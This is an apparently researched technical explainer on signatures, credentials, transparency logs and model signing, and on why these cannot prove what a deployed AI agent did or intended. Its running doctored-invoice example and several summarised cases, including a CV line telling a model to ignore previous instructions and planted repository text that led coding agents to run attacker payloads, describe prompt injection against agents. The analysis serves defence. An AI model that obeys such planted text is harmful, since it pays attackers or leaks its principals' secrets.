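# Signatures and verifiable credentials for the actions of deployed AI agents

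## Signatures, credentials and AI agents: the basics

A digital signature is a string of bits that a person or program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Software publishers sign their programs this way. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. Signatures can already show who published the program or the model inside it, and whether anyone has altered the files, but they do not yet show, in a form that an outsider can check, what a running agent did, on whose authority it acted, or which model chose the action. Most of the designs meant to provide this evidence are preprints, drafts or young products from 2025 and 2026. They build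 on a few older components, which this section describes first.

### Hashes, keys and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes an input of any length, from a one-line payment order to a model file of several hundred gigabytes, and returns a string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the federal standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the function to have two properties. It must be one-way, so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given new output. It must also be collision-resistant, so that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint. If two people compute the same hash from their copies of a file, the copies are identical for all practical purposes, and if someone changes "account A" to "account B"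 in a payment order, the hash changes completely. Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who made the file.

A signer needs a key pair, which consists of a secret key sk (NIST calls it the private key) and a corresponding public key pk. To sign a message m, the signer usually hashes it, then feeds the hash and sk into the signing algorithm, which returns a signature s. The verifier runs Verify(pk, m, s), which returns 1 if the signature is valid and 0 if it is not. If even one character of m has changed since signing, the result is 0. The approved algorithms also aim to make it infeasible for anyone without sk to produce a valid signature on a new message.

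An answer of 1 shows only that someone holding the secret key signed message m. The holder may have stolen the key. The message may be false or carry a date that the signer made up, and the signer may have signed other messages that the verifier never sees. A program that has the key may sign any message it receives, even if no person has read it.

NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures* lists two assurances that a signature provides: that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that the information did not change afterwards. The first requires more than a mathematical check, so the standard distinguishes verification, which is that check, from validation, which adds evidence that the claimed signer owns the key pair and possesses the private key, and that the public key is mathematically sound. To show why proof of ownership is needed, NIST gives the example of someone who generates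 a key pair, signs a message and claims that the signatory was the President of the United States. The signature would pass verification. Proof of possession is needed because, without it, a dishonest party can get its own name attached to a public key that another party already uses, and then claim that party's messages as its own.

If someone else generates the key pair for the owner, that party also knows the private key, so the owner has to trust them not to sign in the owner's place. This risk is significant for AI agents, because whoever runs the machine can often access the agent's keys.

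### Certificates and verifiable credentials

A certificate is the usual way to tie a public key to a name. The owner of a key pair proves its identity to a certification authority that both the owner and the verifier trust, and the authority signs a short record containing the name and the public key. The verifier then checks the authority's signature on the certificate and uses the public key in the certificate to check the owner's signature on the message. This gives the verifier a named signer, but the verifier now depends on the authority, which may have checked the owner's identity carelessly or not at all.

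Identity-bound signing is a variant that uses short-lived keys. A person logs in to a verified account, or a running program proves which workload it is, and receives a certificate for the key. Sigstore, a public service for signing software, works this way, so publishers don't have to guard a secret key for years.

A certificate of this kind mostly covers names and keys. Transactions often depend on other facts, such as whether a person holds a degree or an employee may sign contracts. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has a general format for such facts, called the verifiable credential. In *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2025), an issuer makes and signs claims about a subject, a holder keeps the credential and presents it when needed, and a verifier checks it. In the paper's running example, a university issues a credential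 stating that Pat is one of its alumni, and Pat holds it and could show it to an employer. The holder and subject are often the same, though a parent can hold a child's credential. The subject can also be a thing, and nothing in the format prevents a firm from issuing a credential about a piece of software.

Verifying a credential shows that it is an authentic and current statement by its issuer. Sporny and colleagues caution that this does not show that the claims are true. A diploma mill, for example, can issue credentials that pass every cryptographic test. The verifier therefore has to decide by its own rules which issuers to believe about which claims.

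Issuers also need a way to revoke credentials. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) specifies a list of bits for this purpose. The issuer assigns each credential a position in the list, signs and publishes the list, and changes the credential's bit from 0 to 1 to revoke it. The verifier fetches the list and checks that position. Revocation is permanent, while suspension, which uses its own list or a separate entry, can be undone. The list has at least 131,072 positions to protect holders' privacy. If every credential had its own web address for status checks, the issuer of a driving licence would learn each time a bar checked the holder's age. With a shared list, the issuer sees only that someone fetched the status of a large group of credentials. The list compresses to a few hundred bytes because nearly all the bits are 0.

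A credential check can give the wrong result if the verifier uses a status list from the wrong time. A verifier using a copy stored this morning will accept a credential that the issuer revoked at noon. Someone checking months later whether a credential was valid on the day of a payment needs a copy of that day's list, because the current list shows only current status.

### Transparency logs

A signer can sign two contradictory statements and show each to a different audience, or backdate a statement. A transparency log, an append-only public record in which outsiders can detect later changes to entries, makes this easier to catch. The best-known use is for the certificates behind secure websites. Domain owners watch the logs for certificates that an authority has issued for their domain without their request. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an experimental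 specification from the internet's main standards body, states that the logs do not prevent wrong certificates but let interested parties find them. Transparency logs can also hold other data, including receipts, which are signed records of single actions.

The log rests on a Merkle tree, a structure that condenses any number of entries into one hash. Take a log with four entries, d0 to d3. Write H for the hash function and || for joining two strings end to end:

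```
L0 = H(00 || d0)    L1 = H(00 || d1)    L2 = H(00 || d2)    L3 = H(00 || d3)
N01 = H(01 || L0 || L1)                 N23 = H(01 || L2 || L3)
R = H(01 || N01 || N23)
```

The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, the root R, which it signs and publishes. The prefixes 00 and 01 distinguish entries from inner nodes. Without them, someone could present the string L0 || L1 as an entry, and its hash would match N01.

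Suppose an auditor has a copy of d3 and wants proof that it is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, L2 and N01. The auditor computes L3 from d3, combines L2 with L3 to get N23, combines N01 with N23, and compares the result with the signed root R. If they match, d3 is in the tree, because a different entry could produce the same root only through a collision in the hash function. The auditor doesn't need to see d0, d1 or d2. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries has about 20 hashes.

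A related proof shows that entries have only been added to the end of the log. Suppose three more entries arrive and the log condenses them into one hash, M. The root of the seven-entry tree is then H(01 || R || M). An auditor who kept the old root R needs only M to confirm that the first four entries are still there, unaltered and in the same order.

Two gaps remain. The first is that a dishonest log can keep two versions and show them to different clients, so Laurie and colleagues treat the log as a trusted third party. Detecting this requires a further arrangement, such as clients comparing the roots they have received. The second, more basic gap is that an inclusion proof covers only entries that someone submitted. If nobody submits a record of an event, the event is missing from the log even though every proof still verifies. Something other than inclusion proofs must therefore ensure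 completeness, the property that a record contains every action.

### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and the pattern is typical. The agent software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The call is then executed, the software appends the result to the prompt, and the model reads the whole prompt again and picks the next step. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds. The text the model reads at each step is called its context.

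When an agent books a flight or pays a bill, its software sends a request to an outside service, which executes it. In Codex, the agent software instead runs many of the calls itself, on the user's own machine. An action here means a single request by a running agent that reads or changes something outside the agent. The model produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into a request. The model's choice and the request that reaches the service are therefore separate, and usually held by different companies, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

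The context is also a poor record. According to Bolin, OpenAI's server supplies the system message and fixes the order of the opening parts of the prompt, so the party running the agent does not write all of the model's input. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of which is an opaque encrypted block. Anyone who later wants to know what was in the context at a given step needs a copy saved at that step.

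The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator runs the agent and controls the machines it runs on. The service is the website, API (an interface through which programs send requests) or tool that receives the agent's request. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a firm runs its own agent. An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, another agent working under it. Authority then passes down a delegation chain from the principal to the agent and then to the sub-agent.

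An agent processes its principal's instructions in the same context as everything else it reads, such as web pages and strangers' emails. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection because a database has separate channels for commands and data. A language model has no such separation, since it predicts the next piece of text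 from all the text so far, and David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate the weakness. He advises putting ordinary, rule-based limits on what the system can do and planning for some attacks to succeed.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that all 13 of the 2025-generation models in a public competition followed planted instructions, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts. They consider these rates an upper bound because the attackers knew more than they normally would. Even the lowest rate is a concern for a payment system, since an attacker can send as many invoices as they like.

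### The doctored invoice

A firm might let an agent handle its incoming invoices and pay approved suppliers up to 2,000 euros per invoice without asking anyone. The firm is the principal. The operator is a software company that runs the agent on its own servers and rents the model from a third company. The service is the firm's bank, which accepts payment orders through an API and executes them.

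An invoice for 1,940 euros arrives, apparently from an approved supplier. The name, logo and amount look right, but an attacker has added a few lines to the notes field saying that the supplier has changed banks and that payment must go to a new account. When the agent reads the invoice, the model treats these lines as an instruction and produces a tool call containing the attacker's account number. The bank then pays the money into that account.

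The story is invented, but two security vendors describe similar attacks. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* works through a hypothetical invoice with a planted instruction to update a supplier's bank details. Blue41 points out that an attacker can put text in front of a bank's own AI assistant by sending a tiny transfer with a crafted payment reference. Both companies sell defences against this kind of fraud, and neither establishes how often such attacks happen. The mechanism is still sound. As Eftsure observes, an agent that follows the planted instruction passes the permission check, because the firm did give it that access.

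In the invoice case, too, the agent stayed within every limit. The supplier was on the list, the amount was 60 euros under the ceiling, and the firm had set no rule about account numbers. If the agent signed the payment order, the signature was genuine.

A month later the real supplier asks for its money. The firm says it never agreed to pay that account. The operator says its software worked correctly and the document was at fault. The model company wants to know whether its model produced the call. The bank has a valid order and sees no reason to refund the payment, and the supplier denies having sent the invoice. Each of them has some records, but could have edited most of them since. What could each of them prove to an auditor or a judge who trusts none of them?

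## How code and models are signed, and what the signature proves

The operator in the invoice case would probably begin its defence by showing that the agent program on its servers is the one its developers released, unaltered. Its evidence would be a signature over an artifact, meaning a fixed digital object such as a program, a container image or a file of model weights. Software publishers have used such signatures the longest, and the newer schemes for models and agents borrow their methods.

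### Signing with an account instead of a key

If a thief copies a publisher's long-lived secret key, every artifact signed with that key comes under suspicion. The publisher then has to distribute a new public key and, according to Sigstore, convince users that the announcement doesn't come from the attacker. According to Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026), most teams facing the burden of managing such keys don't sign. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, has disabled the older PGP signatures, and Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes the replacement, which uses Sigstore.

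Sigstore lets the publisher sign with an account it already has. Sigstore documents the process as follows:

1. The signing tool creates a new key pair in memory.
2. The publisher logs in to an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the provider returns a token that names the account. An automated build workflow can get a token that names the workflow, with no person present.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certification authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to that identity. The certificate expires within minutes.
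4. The tool signs the artifact with the secret key.
5. The tool sends the artifact's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a transparency log, which adds an entry with a timestamp. (Some newer designs reuse such logs for agents' actions, a subject for a later section.)
6. The tool discards the secret key.

The certificate is valid for only a few minutes and has expired by the time anyone verifies the signature, so the timestamp has to show that the signing took place during those minutes. A user who downloads the artifact a year later checks that the signature matches the file, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that Rekor logged the signature while the certificate was valid. The user also has to supply the identity they expect and compare it with the name in the certificate. A user who skips this comparison will accept a file signed by anyone with a GitHub account, because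 the signature passes all the other checks.

Expected identities are awkward to specify. When a GitHub workflow signs a release, the certificate names the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag of the source code. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) applied to past releases a rule that raises an alert whenever any of these changes from one release to the next. The rule flagged 125 of the 165 packages with at least two such signatures, largely because many projects sign each release from a new tag. Ignoring the branch and tag cut the number to 23. Users can also record the identity they expect in a lock file, which lists the exact versions that a project installs. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that such a file would have alerted users to malicious releases that an attacker uploaded directly to PyPI, if the project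 had been using attestations.

Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but the publisher now depends on the security of an account. If someone hijacks the account, Fulcio will issue them a genuine certificate. Under Sigstore's *Security model*, account owners have to detect this themselves by watching the transparency log where Fulcio publishes every certificate, as domain owners do for website certificates. If nobody watches the log, the misuse may go unnoticed.

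### Build provenance

A signature of this kind ties a file to an account but does not show how the account holder made the file. Build provenance adds a signed record of the source code, the workflow and the other inputs. The usual format is the in-toto statement. Its two main parts are the subject, which lists one or more artifacts with their hashes, and the predicate, which contains the claim about them, such as a build record or a test result.

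SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for these build records that grades how hard they are to falsify. At level 1 of its build track, a record exists, but the publisher could have written it by hand. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. At level 3, the platform also isolates builds from one another and prevents the build's own steps from accessing the signing key, so even the project's maintainers would struggle to forge a record. Google (2023) proposed applying SLSA to models as well.

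*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) notes that in-toto doesn't require a verifier to evaluate every subject in a statement, and that SLSA doesn't require the list of dependencies to be complete. A tool can therefore comply with both specifications and still leave files unchecked.

An outsider can test a build record by repeating the build. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to automatically rebuild the latest release of 34,005 packages from four registries. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed from the published file only in details such as timestamps or documentation. Among packages without provenance, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry, and on npm (the main JavaScript registry) and PyPI only about half of the attempts reached the comparison step.

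A larger share of packages with provenance could be verified, but the provenance itself explains little of the difference. When the team rebuilt the same packages with and without the provenance, using it raised the verified share by at most 3.6 percentage points. The rest came from the build practices of the projects that adopt provenance. Provenance usually omits details that a rebuild needs, such as the exact version of each build tool. It can also point to the wrong source code, because some workflows edit the source after they start, while the provenance lists the revision that triggered them.

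### Signing a whole model

A model usually consists of many files, including weights, configuration and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units that the model reads. With a separate signature on each file, a user would have many signatures to fetch and check, and an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works. For files f1 to fn, the signer computes

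```
manifest  = (name1, H(f1)), (name2, H(f2)), ..., (namen, H(fn))
signature = Sign(sk, manifest)
```

and stores both in a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged. The verifier checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results. Publishers can sign through Sigstore, with a company certificate or with a bare key.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this format and sorts the possible claims into three types. An integrity claim states that a model has a certain hash, a provenance claim that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and a property claim that it has some quality, such as a benchmark score. Each holds only "as attested by identity A", so users must first decide whether they trust A. CoSAI also advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, because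 an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Users should ideally verify the model again just before loading it into memory.

The best-known deployment is NVIDIA's. According to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and was the first major model hub to do so. To verify a model, a user downloads it with its signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs one command. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature protects the model on its way to the user but not during training. The catalogue also includes models that others trained, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The Llama page has a "Signed" badge, but users verify the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it identifies NVIDIA as the publisher and isn't evidence that the weights came from Meta.

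Adoption by other hubs is hard to find. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, still named NVIDIA's catalogue as their example of a hub that signs. Their own subject is a more awkward problem, which is that many people never run the files that the publisher signed. They download a quantized copy, in which someone, usually a third party, has stored the weights at lower precision, often about 4 bits each, to make the model smaller. Liu and Tsai write the copy Q as

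```
Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)
```

The same original weights can produce many different quantized versions, depending on the quantization recipe, the calibration data, the tokenizer and other components, and the environment, including the compiler and processor. A user therefore can't tell from a signature on the original weights which quantized version to accept. The third party that quantizes the model could sign its version, but a dishonest one can sign a copy with a backdoor just as validly. To tie a quantized version to the original weights, someone has to repeat the transformation and get the same hash.

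In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded all the inputs that Liu and Tsai's protocol requires, partly because the file format has no field for E. For 148 of the repositories, an outsider could still in principle obtain the source weights and calibration data. In a trial on eight files from four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced one file using only the information on the model's page, and seven on x86 machines using the detailed recipe and the right compiler setting. The setting determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it computes a × b + c, which is enough to change the stored weights.

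Publishers could therefore close most of this gap for recent files by disclosing a few small details. Rebuilding still doesn't protect anyone if the original weights were prepared so that honest quantization produces a harmful model. It also doesn't help the operator in the invoice case, who rents its model through an API and has no weights to hash.

### Signed agent cards

An agent card is a file that describes an agent's endpoint (the address for requests) and tools so that other agents can work with it. In Red Hat's Rossoctl, software for managing agents on a cluster of machines, each running agent has a cryptographic identity, which a controller checks before accepting the agent's card. But an attacker who gains access to where the card is stored can replace it with one that redirects traffic or contains poisoned tool descriptions. The identity check still succeeds because the program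 serving the false card is genuine.

Red Hat addresses this attack by having the build workflow sign the card through Sigstore and attach SLSA provenance. The controller verifies the signature, checks that the signer matches the expected repository and workflow, and confirms that the signing is in the log. Editing a signed card invalidates its signature, and a new card signed with a different account fails the identity check.

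Even in enforcement mode, the controller accepts cards that have no Sigstore signature. Red Hat chose this so that teams could migrate gradually, but it seems to let an attacker easily avoid the check by substituting an unsigned card. Red Hat also says that neither the signature nor the runtime identity proves that the agent has the skills it claims. The work is open source and not part of a supported product. Other designs go further by making a certificate's validity depend on the agent's current tools, and the section on credentials for running agents covers them.

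### How many publishers sign

Published figures for the adoption of signing range from under 1% to over 50%, mainly because they count different things. PyPI (2025) counted uploads over a year. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases since April 2024, and Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of packages across four whole registries. For models, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) looked for signed commits (changes to the files in a repository).

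| What the count covers | Share with signatures or provenance | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads to PyPI in 2025 | 17% | PyPI |
| Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly drawn npm packages with regular releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Latest releases on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | Solarin and colleagues |
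| 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face | 0.21% | *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* |

PyPI's figure counts a project that publishes every week about fifty times, while Solarin and colleagues count it once and also include dormant packages. Their lowest and highest values aren't strictly comparable either, because crates.io, the Rust registry, records which workflow published a package but provides no signed attestation. The Hugging Face figure predates OMS. At the time, users could do little to check those signatures independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" labels.

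Whether a package is signed seems to depend more on registries' defaults and rules than on individual decisions. PyPI and npm both offer trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from a build workflow that the project has registered in advance. According to Sigstore, PyPI projects that do this with the standard GitHub tool produce attestations automatically. Maven Central, a registry for Java, requires a PGP signature on every file, so nearly every package there has one. npm signs every release with its own key, which confirms that the file came from npm but not who wrote it.

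### How many users verify

Figures for verification are much scarcer. PyPI's review of 2025 reports how many uploads had attestations, but not how often anyone checked one. The clearest evidence concerns AI coding assistants, which now install packages for their users. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) distinguishes between opening a signature file and running a command that verifies it, and reports that no assistant verified a signature or attestation in any of 2,114 trials. The assistants fetched the signature or key in 2 of 192 trials with a valid signature and in 1 of 192 with a signature from the wrong issuer. Because they never verified the signature, they could not detect the wrong issuer.

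Human users may do better, but there is little evidence that they find verification easy. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) analyses problems that users reported with identity-based signing tools and lists verification among the parts that most often cause trouble.

Installation software can run some checks automatically. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that refuses a release if it has weaker evidence than an earlier release. The setting checks only that evidence is present, not that the right party signed it. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had enabled it, which is a lower bound because the search didn't cover private projects.

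The setting also blocks legitimate software. With it enabled, 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages failed to install at their latest version. One security fix, version 6.3.1 of the package semver, caused 14 of these failures because a maintainer had published it by hand, without the provenance that earlier releases carried. Of the repositories using the setting, 994 had made an exception for semver 6.3.1.

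### What a valid signature leaves open

A signed artifact can be harmful. Santos-Grueiro's review of npm malware reports found 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers, the same route that legitimate releases take. In 2024, two malicious releases of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package on PyPI, also came through the project's own workflow. Attestations didn't stop those releases, but Martin-Jones says in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that they helped responders work out what had happened. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. A model trained on poisoned data can still carry a valid signature.

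The artifact may also be outdated. Sigstore uses short-lived certificates partly to avoid revocation, so a publisher who discovers a dangerous flaw in an old version can't cancel its signature, which will still verify years later. An attacker who controls a download site can offer users that old version, so users need another way to check which version is current.

Finally, a valid signature may come from the wrong party. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of attacks with stolen credentials, pnpm's rule caught 17 malicious releases because they lacked evidence that had accompanied earlier releases. The attackers could have got 15 of them past the rule by adding evidence, and for 13 of those, provenance from a repository they controlled would have been enough. The signature would have been valid and the certificate accurate, so a user would have had to know the project's real repository to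 notice the difference.

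## Why a signed artifact says little about a later action

Suppose that in the invoice case, the developers signed the agent program through Sigstore, with a build record at SLSA level 3, and the operator verified both before installing it. The model company signs its weights and checks them whenever it loads them. The bank's software library for sending payment orders also has a valid signature. An auditor who repeats these checks after the payment finds nothing wrong.

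The 1,940 euros still go to the attacker. The model follows the planted lines, the agent program signs the resulting payment order, and the bank verifies that signature and pays. The signed files are all unchanged, because the attacker only had to write an invoice, which didn't exist when the developers signed the program.

ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity* describes an attack by the AI Now Institute on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in modes where the agent approves its own commands. The researchers planted text in the documentation of an open-source library and asked the agents for a security review. The text could lead the agents to run a malicious program without warning the user, and it worked unchanged on four models from the two companies. The attack required no change to the agents or the models, so any signatures on them would have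 stayed valid.

### A fixed file and a later choice

With conventional software, an auditor can infer quite a lot from a signature. For example, an invoice program might look up each supplier's account number in a list and never let the notes field affect that number. The auditor can verify this in the source code, use the build record to confirm that the signed program came from that source, and so rule out an attack through the notes field.

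An agent program offers no such assurance, because any sentence in the notes field can affect any value in the tool call. Even when its files are signed, the agent can make almost any payment that its tools and the bank's API allow, depending on text that arrives later. Microsoft (2026) found a similar weakness in the Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Anthropic's agent inside a project's automated workflows. The Action could expose the workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content from GitHub.

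The firm could ask suppliers to sign their invoices, which would have stopped the forged one if ordinary software checked the signature before the model saw the text. But an agent that handles invoices probably also reads emails, web pages and delivery notes, most of them unsigned. An attacker who hijacked a supplier's account could also send a properly signed invoice with the same planted lines.

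The agent's own signature on the payment order doesn't rule out manipulation either, because the program signs whatever order results from the model's tool call. Anyone who can steer the model can therefore obtain valid signatures without stealing the key. Keeping the key in a secure chip prevents copying but not this misuse.

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost more than $6.3 billion in October 2026 to attackers who misused signing systems. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), which summarises the company's initial report, the attackers infected an employee's computer through a fake recruitment process, then used an internal AI tool to take over two engineers' devices. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a script that launched the theft. Binance had reported no evidence that its wallets' private keys had leaked.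 Trail of Bits' *After Binance, check what your signing systems can approve* (2026) explains that the attackers didn't need the keys, because a compromised server with permission to request signatures can misuse a key without extracting it. An agent that can request signatures poses the same risk, and an attacker may be able to take control of it with a few lines of text.

Even a genuine, unaltered request can have different effects in different systems. Suppose the bank accepts orders of the form "pay supplier 17 1,940 euros". The money goes to the account that the supplier list shows for number 17 at that moment, so someone who edits the list can redirect the payment without changing the order. In the bank's test system, the same order moves no money.

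The Binance theft included an example of this. On the Ethereum blockchain, a wallet can sign a standing instruction to run certain code whenever someone calls its account. The instruction stays in force until someone uses the wallet's key to change or clear it. Trail of Bits reports that such an instruction allowed repeated transfers without further signatures from Binance, including transfers of money that arrived after the first theft. Anyone assessing the signature when it was made would have had to know what the code could do with future deposits.

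Files that an agent works on can have the same problem. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN team prepared a code repository with no obvious malicious content. Its routine setup steps could lead Claude Code to fetch a payload through DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and run it, giving the attacker a command line on the developer's machine. Signatures on every file in the repository would have remained valid whatever payload the agent fetched. The agent can also change after someone has certified it, for example by acquiring new tools, which the section on credentials covers.

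Several parties contribute to a single action. The firm set the payment limits, the operator wrote the standing instructions, the model company supplied the model and the attacker supplied the account number. *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds agents for security testing. Meged attacked coding agents in three vendors' own repositories, using the vendors' default configurations, and obtained secrets from Anthropic's. In these attacks, one stage approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output because that was the default. Meged argues that neither decision was wrong alone, but together they leaked the secrets. The secrets would still have leaked if each stage had signed an accurate record of its own decision.

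### Seven claims about one payment

People who ask for "proof of what the agent did" may mean several things. *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* describes an attestation as a signed assertion whose meaning depends on what system produced it, how the signing key is protected, and what the verifier takes it to assert. It therefore helps to separate the claims someone might make about the payment in the invoice case.

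| Claim | Possible signer | What a forger would need | Can cryptography establish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Origin of the artifact:** this agent program came from this developer, unaltered | The developer or its build workflow | The developer's key or account, or control of the workflow | Yes, but not that the program is safe |
| **Identity of the running instance:** this copy of the agent sent the order | The instance, with a key certified by the operator, an outside authority or the machine's processor | The instance's key, or a certificate issued in its name; the operator can often get either | Partly. It shows who holds the key, while the link between key and program depends on the certifier |
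| **Authority:** the firm allowed this agent to pay approved suppliers up to 2,000 euros | The firm, as principal | The firm's key, or an employee who signs without understanding the grant | Yes, for the grant and its written limits, if the verifier knows the firm's key |
| **Computation:** this model produced this tool call from this context | The model company or a processor; some designs use a mathematical proof instead | The signer's key, or a flaw in the hardware or the proof method | In principle, at a cost that depends on the method |
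| **The action itself:** the bank received this order and paid this account | The bank, a gateway or the agent's side | The signer's key; whoever holds it can also sign a false record | Partly. It shows what the signer stated, and matching records from opposed parties are stronger |
| **Completeness of the record:** the agent made no other payments | A party that every payment must pass through | A way to omit a record or bypass the recorder, without necessarily having a key | Not alone. It can expose deleted entries but not an action that nobody recorded |
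| **Agreement with what the principal wanted:** the firm wanted to pay this account | Nobody; the firm can only sign something narrower, such as approval of one order | Nothing; a planted sentence can produce an unwanted payment with genuine signatures | No |

The first six claims can all be true of the payment to the attacker. Evidence for them would still matter in the dispute. For example, proof of the computation could show that the model produced the attacker's account number, which would clear the operator's staff of typing it in. If the bank and the operator each signed a record of the order and the records matched, neither could later claim that the order had named a different account. The auditor would then know how the payment happened, but not who should bear the loss.

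### What the principal wanted

A signature covers a particular string of bits, so the firm can sign its wishes only after putting them into words. The firm in the example wanted to pay its suppliers and not thieves, but it didn't consider a change of bank account when it set the agent's limits. The signed limits therefore don't mention new accounts, which could mean that the agent may accept them or that nobody had thought about them.

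The firm can write stricter rules, such as allowing the agent to pay only into accounts already on file. That rule would have blocked this payment, and bank software could enforce it. It turns part of what the firm wanted into a limit on the agent's authority, which a signature can cover. But it would also block payments to a real supplier that has changed banks, so the firm would need an exception with its own conditions. A finite set of rules is unlikely to cover every case in which the firm would object.

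At the other extreme, the firm could have an employee sign each payment order after seeing the supplier's name, the amount and the account number on a screen. The signature is good evidence that the employee approved that order, but if the forged invoice has convinced them that the supplier changed banks, they will approve a payment to the attacker's account. The order may also differ from what the screen showed. *CAVA* (Wang, 2026), a preprint from a company with a commercial product in this area, calls it "approval drift" when a person approves one description and a different action follows. Tying the approval to an exact description of the action, which the section on receipts covers, can prevent that mismatch, but it can't correct the employee's mistaken belief about who owns the account.

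A second model could check each payment against the firm's instructions and sign its verdict. This may catch many bad payments, but the signature would show only that a particular model gave that verdict. If the second model reads the same invoice, the attacker's text may mislead it too. The AI Now Institute's result on four models suggests that using a different vendor's model isn't a reliable defence.

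The firm could also sign a statement afterwards that it never wanted the payment. But a customer who regrets a legitimate purchase has a reason to sign the same statement, and the signature will verify whether or not the signer is honest. An outsider has to judge the claim from other evidence, such as the firm's instructions, its earlier payments and what it did when it learned of the new account. Signatures can protect that evidence from later changes, but the outsider still has to interpret it.

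### A commit by a coding agent

The distinction between artifact and action is least clear for coding agents. Most programmers use a program called Git to record changes to their code as commits. A commit is an artifact, because it has fixed contents and a hash. Sending it to a shared repository is an action, because it changes something outside the agent. The commit's contents determine much of that action's effect, so a signature on the commit covers more of the effect than a signature on the agent program does. A reviewer can also read the change before accepting it.

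*Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult* (Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) explains that Git separates three roles. The author writes the change, the committer records it as a commit, and the pusher uploads it to the shared repository. Only the pusher has to log in to the server. The names and email addresses of the author and committer come from settings on the user's own computer, which can be set to anything. The committer can sign the commit, and the signature covers the change, the message, both names and the state of the files. It shows that the holder of the committer's key signed a commit naming the author, but not that the author agreed.

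A coding agent usually works with its user's settings. *The Attribution Problem* (kody-w, 2026) describes 338 lines of code that Claude Code wrote and Git attributed to kody-w. The request to merge the code included the line "Generated with Claude Code", but the author field and the list of contributors showed only the human. If the user's settings make Git sign every commit, the agent's commits will carry the user's valid signature. Giving the agent its own key would distinguish its commits from the user's, but the signature would still not show which model wrote the code or what instructions it had read.

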